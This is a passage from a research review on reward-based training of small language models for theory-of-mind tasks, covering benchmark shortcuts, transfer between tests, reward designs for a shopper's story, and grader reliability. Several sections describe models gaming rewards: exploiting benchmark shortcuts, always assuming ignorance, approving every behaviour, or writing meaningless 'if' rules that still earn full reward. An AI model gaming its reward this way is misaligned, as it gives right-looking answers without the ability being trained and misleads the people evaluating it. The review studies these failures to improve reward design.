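Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found the same reversal more clearly. They trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave), with 900 training questions from each set. A right answer earned 1 point and the correct layout 0.1. The table shows the Hi-ToM results for the model trained only on Hi-ToM questions up to the third order.

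| Order of the question | Untrained, reasoning step by step | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Second | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Third | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| Fourth | 34.2 | 94.2 |

The model did best on the simplest questions before training but worst on them afterwards. Sarangi and Salam take this as evidence that the model had learned statistical patterns in the stories.

The improvement didn't carry over to other tests. On OpenToM's questions about where characters think things are, how full they think a container is and how easy they think it is to reach, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step. On FANToM questions that ask for a list of the characters who know something, the best trained model scored 45.9%, compared with 43.0% without training. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered the model's accuracy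 on FANToM's standard questions from 27.0% to 14.5%.

The models' answers to OpenToM's questions didn't improve, even though those questions are about beliefs, like the ones the models had trained on. This doesn't show whether predictions of behaviour would improve even less, because OpenToM also differs from the training data in its style of story and its question format. Training might carry over more easily to a behaviour question about a familiar kind of story than to a belief question about an unfamiliar kind.

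### The leaving-the-scene rule

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a rule that can explain the strange results on Hi-ToM. The rule is to answer the question about Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan with the place where the beans were when Ann left the room. This is usually sound reasoning for a simple question about what Ann thinks. It also gives the right answer to the nested question, even though it ignores the other three people. The rule correctly answers 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

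A model that learned this rule would do better on the hardest questions than on the easier ones, as the trained models did. We can't tell from their scores whether they used this exact rule, but they could have scored as well without anything more sophisticated.

Zhong and colleagues found the rule while auditing eight tests. They showed a language model some examples from each test, asked it for rules that might predict the answers without any reasoning about minds, and tried each rule on other questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points above guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also checked for simple links between the wording of an option and whether it was correct. They found shortcuts in four of the tests: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi.

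In ExploreToM, for example, 58% of the questions are about which room something is in, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Using these two rules gives the right answer to about 87% of all the questions.

The case against ToMi is weaker because it rests on two rules that are correct ways to answer questions about facts. One rule gives an object's final place when the question asks where it "really" is, and the other gives its first place when the question asks where it was at the beginning. These rules show that many ToMi questions don't test theory of mind, but not that the belief questions can be answered with a shortcut.

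SimpleToM was not among the eight tests, but a model could get full reward on its attribution questions by always answering "No". Training on these questions could therefore raise the attribution score to 100% without improving the model's understanding of what characters know.

### What happens when the data has no known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on tests with shortcuts and on tests where they had found none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about the speakers' beliefs, knowledge, wishes, intentions and emotions.

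| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Rewards | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 94.3 | 95.8 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 | 56.8 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 | 63.5 |

Training with rewards on ExploreToM raised the model's score on that test by 32 points but lowered its Hi-ToM score by 8. Supervised training on the same data lowered the Hi-ToM score by about as much, so the data seems to have caused the drop rather than the rewards.

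Reward training on OpenToM gave better results, but little of the 43-point gain carried over. The model improved by 3 points on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM. The ExploreToM gain is harder to interpret because a model can improve on that benchmark by learning one of its shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues trained a model only on OpenToM's first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones, which ask what one character thinks another believes. Its accuracy on these rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. So rewards for one kind of question can improve answers to another when the stories are of the same kind. But the second-order questions still ask explicitly about a belief, so the model didn't have to infer that beliefs were relevant.

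They also made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The reward-trained model scored 89.1% on the original OpenToM stories and 81.2% on the altered ones, so it got both versions right for at least 70% of the stories. A model that gave the same answer to both versions would never get both right. For the supervised model, the minimum is 49%.

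The gains from rewards depended on written reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues rewarded the 7B model for correct answers without letting it reason first, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM instead of 89.1%. If rewards mainly improve the reasoning a model writes before answering, they can help with behaviour questions only when the model writes similar reasoning for those questions. On SimpleToM, GPT-4o often didn't write such reasoning unless the prompt mentioned awareness.

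Training on data with shortcuts seems to make the reasoning itself worse. Zhong and colleagues say that models trained this way fail to reason soundly about 90% of the time, but the measurement they report is an average score for logical consistency, given by language models acting as judges. The reasoning of a model trained on ExploreToM scored 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training. This supports the general claim but not the exact percentage.

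### Why the studies disagree

Lu and colleagues report broad generalisation, Sarangi and Salam report none, and Zhong and colleagues report some. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as a new test. Lu and colleagues' fourth-order questions came from the same program as most of their training data, and ToMi's stories are similarly about people who move objects between containers. A rule that works on the training stories could easily work on these too. Sarangi and Salam's new tests had longer stories or required a list of names, so such a rule was less likely to help.

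The choice of training data also matters. All three sets that Sarangi and Salam trained on have shortcuts, according to Zhong and colleagues' audit. A model that earns its rewards through a shortcut learns little that helps on a test where the shortcut fails. This would explain why training on OpenToM helped somewhat on other tests when training on the other two did not.

The studies also differ on whether rewards work better than supervised training. Lu and colleagues found that supervised training often did better, while Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on data without known shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortcuts, and their own results on ExploreToM match Lu and colleagues'.

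But each team also used very different learning rates, which control the size of each update, for the two methods. Lu and colleagues set the rate 20 times higher for supervised training than for rewards, while Zhong and colleagues set it 20 times higher for rewards. In each study, the method with the higher rate usually did better. This may be a coincidence, since the best rate for one method isn't necessarily the best for the other, but neither comparison rules out that the learning rates explain part of the result.

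The studies agree that high scores after training on belief questions don't show that a model has learned to work out beliefs. A model that has learned only a rule about objects and rooms can't apply it to Mary and her crisps.

### Adapting a model to questions about single scenes

The closest thing to a direct test is Saxena and colleagues' experiments with DynToM. They classify questions about a single scene as attribution and questions about how states relate or change as applied. For each test question, they used test-time training to adapt a model to up to four answered single-scene questions. In another condition, the model read the same answered questions in its prompt instead.

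Adaptation barely changed the applied scores. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 17.4%, compared with 26.8% when it read the answered questions. This may mean that what a model learns from attribution questions doesn't carry over, but to tell, we also need to know whether the model got better at those questions.

Saxena and colleagues don't print those scores, but we can estimate them. The scores before adaptation imply that attribution questions make up about 27.7% of the test, so:

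attribution accuracy ≈ (overall accuracy − 0.723 × applied accuracy) ÷ 0.277

The attribution scores after "before" in the table are estimates from this formula.

| Model | Attribution, before | Attribution, adapted | Attribution, examples in prompt | Applied, before | Applied, adapted | Applied, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | about 29 | about 48 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 26.8 |
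| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5 | about 29 | about 44 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 16.6 | about 15 | about 16 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |

The adaptation didn't make any of the models better at attribution, so there was no improvement to carry over. It was only three small steps of supervised training, whereas Lu and colleagues' reward training took 800 steps. The adaptation result is therefore very weak evidence about what rewards would do.

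With examples in the prompt, Llama improved on both kinds of question, while Qwen's attribution score rose by about 13 points and its applied score by less than one. So a model can get much better at questions about single states while barely improving on questions that build on them, though Qwen did so without any training.

Even Llama's improvement may have little to do with the characters' mental states. When the answered questions came from unrelated stories, its overall score rose from 19.7% to 30.4%, almost as much as with questions about the same story (32.6%). The examples probably helped mainly by showing Llama what kind of answer to give. Since DynToM's applied questions aren't about behaviour, even a clear result would not show whether rewards on belief questions improve prediction or judgment of what a person does.

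### The missing experiment

A non-exhaustive search of research papers in October 2026 found no study that rewards a model only on attribution questions and then tests its behaviour predictions and judgments on the same stories. For now, the claim that belief rewards don't carry over to prediction and judgment is an inference from weak transfer between belief tests and from how the rewards work.

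Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, and they cite the gap on SimpleToM as a reason for their work. They used GRPO to train models on four tests, including BigToM, which has both belief and action questions. With rewards for correct answers after free reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B got 92.8% of the BigToM questions right, up from 78.2% without training. But the training set also contained action questions, and they report one score for all question types, so the improvement could have come entirely from training on action questions.

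*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) presents some evidence about the opposite direction, from predicting actions to stating beliefs. Its system predicted actions well and was often among the best at stating beliefs, although it was given no correct beliefs to learn from. A system may therefore need some representation of beliefs to predict actions well, but this doesn't show that a model trained to state beliefs will use them in its predictions. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on belief tests doesn't reliably help models with mathematics, coding or document editing either.

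The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on SimpleToM. Researchers could reward a model for attribution answers on some of the stories, then ask all three kinds of question about the others. They would have to add stories in which the character knows the key information, so that the model couldn't earn the reward by always answering "No". The model should also make enough mistakes to learn from. Qwen-2.5-7B would be suitable, because it got only 83.4% of the existing attribution questions right when Saxena and colleagues tested it. If the questions were equally hard, about 23% of its groups of eight answers would have identical scores.

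The experiment would also need a comparison model trained with rewards on a task unrelated to beliefs. DeepSeek-R1, which made the best judgments of the 21 models on SimpleToM, is known for reward training on mathematics and code. If rewards for arithmetic improved predictions about Mary as much as rewards for stating her beliefs did, the benefit would come from practice in reasoning rather than from learning about beliefs.

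## What would a reward have to check to train applied use?

To train a model to use a person's beliefs, a reward would have to check the model's predictions and judgments as well as its statements about those beliefs. The training stories would also have to include characters who know the key information, because otherwise a model can earn full reward by always assuming ignorance. The most successful training so far nearly closed the gap between stating and using beliefs on SimpleToM. But nobody in SimpleToM knows the key information, so the result doesn't prove that the model learned to use beliefs.

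### Four rewards for Mary's story

For one story, let *b*, *a* and *j* be 1 if the model gets the belief, action and judgment right, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let *s* be a grade between 0 and 1 for the reasoning, and *w* the weight of that grade.

| What the reward checks | Formula |
|---|---|
| The applied answer alone | R = a, or R = j |
| The whole story | R = b × a × j |
| A matched pair of stories | R = a (Mary unaware) × a (Mary aware) |
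| The reasoning steps | R = a + w × s |

Rewarding the applied answer trains the missing ability directly, and strong models still have plenty to learn from it. GPT-5 answers 64.4% of SimpleToM's behaviour questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard, only about 3% of its groups of eight answers would have identical scores and so give GRPO no training signal. But a reward for predictions may not improve judgments. When Saxena and colleagues put a behaviour question and its answer in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, the model's predictions improved but its judgments got worse. They tested prompting rather than training, but the result is still a good reason to reward both.

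The whole-story reward is zero for a model that says Mary is unaware of the mould and then predicts that she will report it. But if the trainer asks all three questions in one prompt, the belief question serves as a reminder, and the model may learn to use beliefs only when the prompt has just mentioned them. The trainer can avoid this by asking each question in a separate prompt and multiplying the scores.

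To make a matched pair, the trainer adds a version in which Mary sees the mould and rewards the model only if it gets both versions right.

A reward for reasoning steps also scores the text that leads to the answer. Good reasoning would state that Mary can't see into the tube, so she doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay. If the reasoning score has a weight *w* of 0.5, good reasoning with the right prediction earns 1.5, bad reasoning with the right prediction earns 1, and good reasoning with the wrong prediction still earns 0.5.

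### What always assuming ignorance earns

The table gives the average reward for four ways of answering. "Balanced" means the character is unaware in half of the stories and aware in the other half.

| Policy | Applied answer, SimpleToM | Whole story, SimpleToM | Applied answer, balanced | Whole story, balanced | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use what Mary knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
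| Always assume ignorance | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Always assume the reader's knowledge | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Guess | ½ | ⅛ | ½ | ⅛ | ¼ |

A model that always assumes the character is ignorant gets a reward of 1 on every SimpleToM story. It averages ½ on a balanced set, where the character is ignorant in only half the stories. It gets 0 on a matched pair if the reward requires both stories to be right, because the character is ignorant in only one of them. Requiring all three answers about a story to be right doesn't change these rewards, since the model gets all three right or all three wrong. Rewarding reasoning steps has the same weakness on SimpleToM, because "the character doesn't know" is sound reasoning in every story.

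Balanced stories are therefore the most important change, because they make using Mary's knowledge the best policy even with a simple reward for each answer. The pair reward adds stronger pressure on the model's weaker side. Suppose a model gets 95% of the unaware versions right and 5% of the aware ones. If its answers to the two versions are independent, it earns an average of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, per pair. Raising its accuracy on the aware versions to 10% would double this, while raising its accuracy on the unaware ones to 100% would add only 0.0025. With a reward for each answer, both improvements would add the same amount.

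However, a model that never gives the right answer for aware characters gets zero reward on every pair, so GRPO has no better answers to reinforce. The trainer would first have to get the model to give both kinds of answer, for example with a short round of supervised training.

Matched pairs can also have shortcuts. If every aware version contains the word "sees" and no unaware version does, a model can earn full reward by looking for that word. To prevent this, some stories would need Mary to see something harmless, or another shopper to see the mould. BigToM has stories like this. In one, a software engineer called Tanya notices that a coworker has brought doughnuts, which has no bearing on her beliefs about her code.

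Nobody seems to have trained a model with a pair reward. The closest thing is the altered stories that Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 write for testing. They inspected their reward-trained model's remaining errors by hand and found that most came from edits that left the right answer unclear. Pairs made this way would need checking before anyone used them for training.

### Social-R1 rewards the steps as well as the answer

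Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, trained two small Qwen3 models to reason in four stages, which they took from a psychological theory of how people process social information. For Mary, the stages might be:

1. Notice the cues. The tube is closed and she is walking to the till.
2. Interpret them. She doesn't know about the mould.
3. Work out the goal. She wants to buy crisps.
4. Choose the response. She will pay.

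The reward combines five scores:

reward = format × length × [2 × answer + c × w × (structure + content)]

The answer score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o scores the structure (whether the reasoning goes through the stages in order), and a separate grading model scores the content (whether each stage fits the story). The weight *w* starts at 1 and grows during training, and *c* is a fixed factor. The length score falls if the reasoning is very short, very long or repetitive. For example, if 20% of the phrases in a text are repeats, it loses more than half its reward.

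The reward adds the structure and content scores to the answer score, so good reasoning gets some credit even when the answer is wrong. It then multiplies that sum by the format and length scores, which means a badly formatted answer gets no reward.

Wu and colleagues wrote ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions, to supply the training data. They trained on 700 of the questions, using 600 steps of GRPO with groups of five answers. The set covers beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech. At least 111 of the 800 questions ask the model to predict someone's actions, but none of the listed question types asks whether someone acted reasonably.

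Wu and colleagues then tested the models' prediction and judgment on SimpleToM, which was not part of the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and rewards | Attribution | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 90.3 | 49.9 | 22.1 |
| 4B, answer only | 92.7 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| 4B, all rewards | 86.5 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94.4 | 57.1 | 33.7 |
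| 8B, answer only | 97.9 | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| 8B, all except content | 98.7 | 83.6 | 98.3 |
| 8B, all except structure | 89.3 | 82.7 | 99.3 |
| 8B, all except length | 97.5 | 91.6 | 99.5 |
| 8B, all rewards | 98.8 | 92.0 | 99.5 |

Most of the gain comes from rewarding the answer. For the 8B model, that reward alone accounts for 29 of the 35 points gained on predicting behaviour and nearly all of the 66 gained on judgment. The other rewards improve behaviour prediction only in combination. Removing either the content or the structure reward makes the 8B model predict slightly worse than it does with the answer reward alone, though differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

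Process rewards matter more on other tests. The 4B model's average score across all eight tests Wu and colleagues used rose from 58.2% to 63.3% with the answer reward and to 68.8% with all rewards. The 8B model's average rose from 58.8% to 70.0% and then to about 73%. The ablation results (from versions trained without one of the rewards) call for some caution, because the paper lists identical scores for the 4B and 8B models without the structure reward in all six categories of one test, probably through a copying error.

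### Did the models learn to use beliefs?

These are by far the largest improvements in judgment from any training described so far. But "reasonable" is the right answer to every judgment question in SimpleToM, and the fully trained 4B model gave that answer for all 1,147 stories.

The same model got only 86.5% of the attribution questions right. In the other 155 or so stories, it answered that the character was likely aware of the problem, then called it reasonable to act as if there were none. If its judgments had followed from those answers, it would have called the behavior unreasonable. So at least some of its high score seems to come from a new tendency to call behavior reasonable.

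The 8B model's attribution score is 98.8%, so its results don't raise the same doubt. But they don't rule it out either, because a model that had learned to approve of everything would also score close to 100% on judgment. Testing on aware versions of the same stories would settle this, since such a model would get all of their judgment questions wrong.

### Rules from perception to action

Oh and colleagues think that models can make each inference but fail to connect them. To fix this, they have the model write a single if-then rule before it answers. For Noor, the barista whose coworker swapped her oat milk, the rule might be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte."

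The training works as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini writes a rule for each question without seeing the answer.
2. The small model first learns to write such rules by copying up to 100 examples per test.
3. In GRPO, it writes eight answers to each question, each with its own rule.
4. A right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 2. A correctly formatted reply, with a rule containing the word "if", earns another half point, and an incorrectly formatted one loses half a point.

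Oh and colleagues compared this with GRPO in which the model reasons freely. Across four tests and five sizes of Qwen2.5, the models averaged 74.2% with rules and 67.0% with free reasoning, and the rules were about half as long. The researchers chose BigToM to test the link from belief to action, and Hi-ToM tests only nested beliefs.

| Qwen2.5 | BigToM, untrained | BigToM, free reasoning | BigToM, rules | Hi-ToM, free reasoning | Hi-ToM, rules |
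|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 51.4 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 87.6 | 91.5 | 32.2 | 48.9 |
| 3B | 73.6 | 90.3 | 92.7 | 32.4 | 44.8 |
| 7B | 78.2 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 46.1 | 57.4 |
| 14B | 82.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 55.7 | 68.0 |

For the two largest models, rules add about a point or less on BigToM but 11 or 12 points on Hi-ToM. If the rules mainly helped models get from beliefs to actions, we would expect the larger gain on BigToM. But these models have little room to improve on BigToM, and its scores combine belief and action questions, so they don't show how much the action answers improved.

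The comparison also favours rules, because only the models that wrote rules were trained to imitate GPT-5-mini before the reward training. Without that step, their advantage over free reasoning shrinks from about 7 points to 0.8, and on BigToM they do slightly worse on average. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the imitation.

None of the four tests includes judgment questions. The test questions were new to the models but came from the same four sets as the training questions. Oh and colleagues balanced the split by question type rather than by scenario, so versions of the same BigToM scenario may well appear in both the training and test data. The study is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than Social-R1's results on SimpleToM.

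### Who decides the right answer?

The program that writes a story about moving beans can also work out where each character thinks the beans are. But somebody has to decide what shoppers usually do before a reward can check a prediction of Mary's next step, and must also choose what "reasonable" means before it can check a judgment of what she did.

People don't always agree on the answers, even after careful checking. For ToMBench-Hard, two annotators answered each question independently, and a group discussed and revised any they disagreed on. People still matched the final answers only 89% of the time overall, and 84% on questions about beliefs.

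Strict rewards penalize such disagreements more heavily. Suppose a sensible person agrees with the key on 89% of questions, independently for each question. They would get all three answers about a story right about 70% of the time (0.89³), and all six answers about a matched pair right only about 50% of the time (0.89⁶). If the reward required all six, a model that answered as people do would get no reward for about half of the pairs.

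One example in the Social-R1 paper seems to have the wrong answer. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where she most likely invites him to go. The story doesn't mention Ethan's tastes. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems the natural guess, but the answer key gives a tour of museums and heritage sites. The writer may have meant Isabella to invite her mother. In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter to an event, and the keyed answer is that he picks an art gallery to suit her.

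The trained 8B model gave the expected answer about Isabella by arguing that the trip was probably a compromise that included her mother's interests. Wu and colleagues present this as human-like reasoning. To me it looks more like a rationalization of a faulty answer key, and a reward based on that key would encourage more such reasoning.

Leaving out disputed questions would make the reward more reliable, but it would remove cases the model needs to learn, such as whether it is careless to buy a second-hand fridge without hearing it run. A trainer could keep these cases, ask the model what share of people would call the act reasonable, and base the reward on how close its estimate is to the share of annotators who did.

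### Reasoning that does not lead to the answer

Rewarding reasoning helps only if the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. The half-billion-parameter model trained by Oh and colleagues wrote the rule "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket," then correctly answered that Noah would look for a sweater in a bucket. The response earned the maximum reward because the rule contains "if" and the answer is right.

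A rule can also make sense but leave out the character's view. In an OpenToM story, Anderson sees that a pear is no longer in the pantry. The 14B model's rule was that if Simon moved the pear, it is no longer in its original place. This rule leaves out what Anderson knows but gives the right answer because his belief is true. In a matched version where he doesn't find out that the pear is gone, the same rule would give the wrong answer, so a pair reward would discourage it.

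Oh and colleagues added the rules to GPT-4o-mini's prompt to check whether they contain useful information. Rules from the two smallest models made its answers worse, while rules from larger models mostly made them better. But some of the larger models' rules include the answer itself, so GPT-4o-mini may have just copied it.

Grading the text more thoroughly doesn't fully solve the problem. The reasoning of Zhong and colleagues' ExploreToM-trained model scored only 1.0 out of 10 for logic but 9.8 for faithfulness to the story, so it would have earned nearly the full reward if only faithfulness had been graded. They also found the reverse problem in a model trained on better data, where about 15% of the errors followed sound reasoning.

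Wu and colleagues had people check the reasoning for 80 questions. The 8B model interpreted the cues correctly in 77.5% of them with the content reward and 71.3% without it. The difference is only five questions, so it is weak evidence that the content reward improves reasoning.

A reward can check some steps without a grader. Zhong and colleagues added a reward for correctly naming whose belief each question is about and who or what that belief concerns. This raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. A similar reward for Mary's story could require the model to write "Mary: unaware" before predicting what she will do. To test whether the prediction depends on that line, a tester could change it to "Mary: aware" and see whether the prediction changes.

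*ZenGen* combines rewards for correct answers with rewards for reasoning about beliefs and knowledge. *MindPower* (2025) rewards robots for reasoning that stays consistent from what they perceive to what they do. Consistency helps but is not enough in Mary's case, because a model could wrongly assume she knew about the mould and then predict, consistently with that assumption, that she would report it.

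### Graders that make the same mistakes

If a grader judges Mary by the facts, it may penalise a model for excusing her. This is a risk with Social-R1 because o3 and GPT-5 were used in making its content grader. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on SimpleToM, o3 got 50.0% of the judgment questions right and GPT-5 got 49.1%.

To limit such errors, Wu and colleagues gave o3 the right answer to each question before it wrote the reference reasoning. GPT-5 then scored other texts against this reasoning, and the grader was trained on 20,000 pairs of better and worse texts. This works well only if the given answer is right, because otherwise o3 has to justify a wrong one. Experts agreed with the finished grader on 87.5% of 200 pairs, so it preferred the text they judged worse in about one pair in eight.

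Telling the grader what the character knows may help. With a mental-state reminder, GPT-5's judgment score on SimpleToM rose from 49.1% to 98.9%. Whoever writes the training stories already knows what each character knows and could include it in the grader's instructions.

### Do people prefer models with better theory of mind?

Even if a reward improves test scores, users may not notice. Gong and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 100 people, who discussed a personal problem such as academic pressure or a crisis at work. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from several versions of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked first.

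Two versions used prompts that told the model either to think ahead and reflect or to take the user's perspective. The others had supervised or reward training on theory of mind tests, with the stories rewritten in the first person. The table gives each version's average rank, where lower is better. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.0 for Llama.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
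|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking prompt | 2.43 | 2.88 |
| Thinking-ahead prompt | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| Supervised training | 2.56 | 2.98 |
| Reward training | not tested | 3.08 |
| Unchanged | 2.53 | 3.09 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Participants barely agreed in their rankings, scoring 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. They may have had different tastes, or the replies may have been too similar to tell apart. Reward-trained Llama came first in 11.3% of rankings, compared with 19.2% for the unchanged model, though their average ranks were almost the same.

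In simulated counselling conversations, both prompts improved GPT-4o's overall scores, but reward training lowered Llama's ethics score from 5.85 to 5.50 on one set and from 5.92 to 5.52 on another.

The study gives reason not to treat higher test scores as a benefit to users, but it provides little evidence about rewards for applied answers. The training followed earlier work on belief tests, and someone who wants support with a problem at work may not have a false belief for the model to notice. A better test would give the model a fact the user doesn't know, such as the hormone in Matt's burger, and check whether the model tells the user about it.
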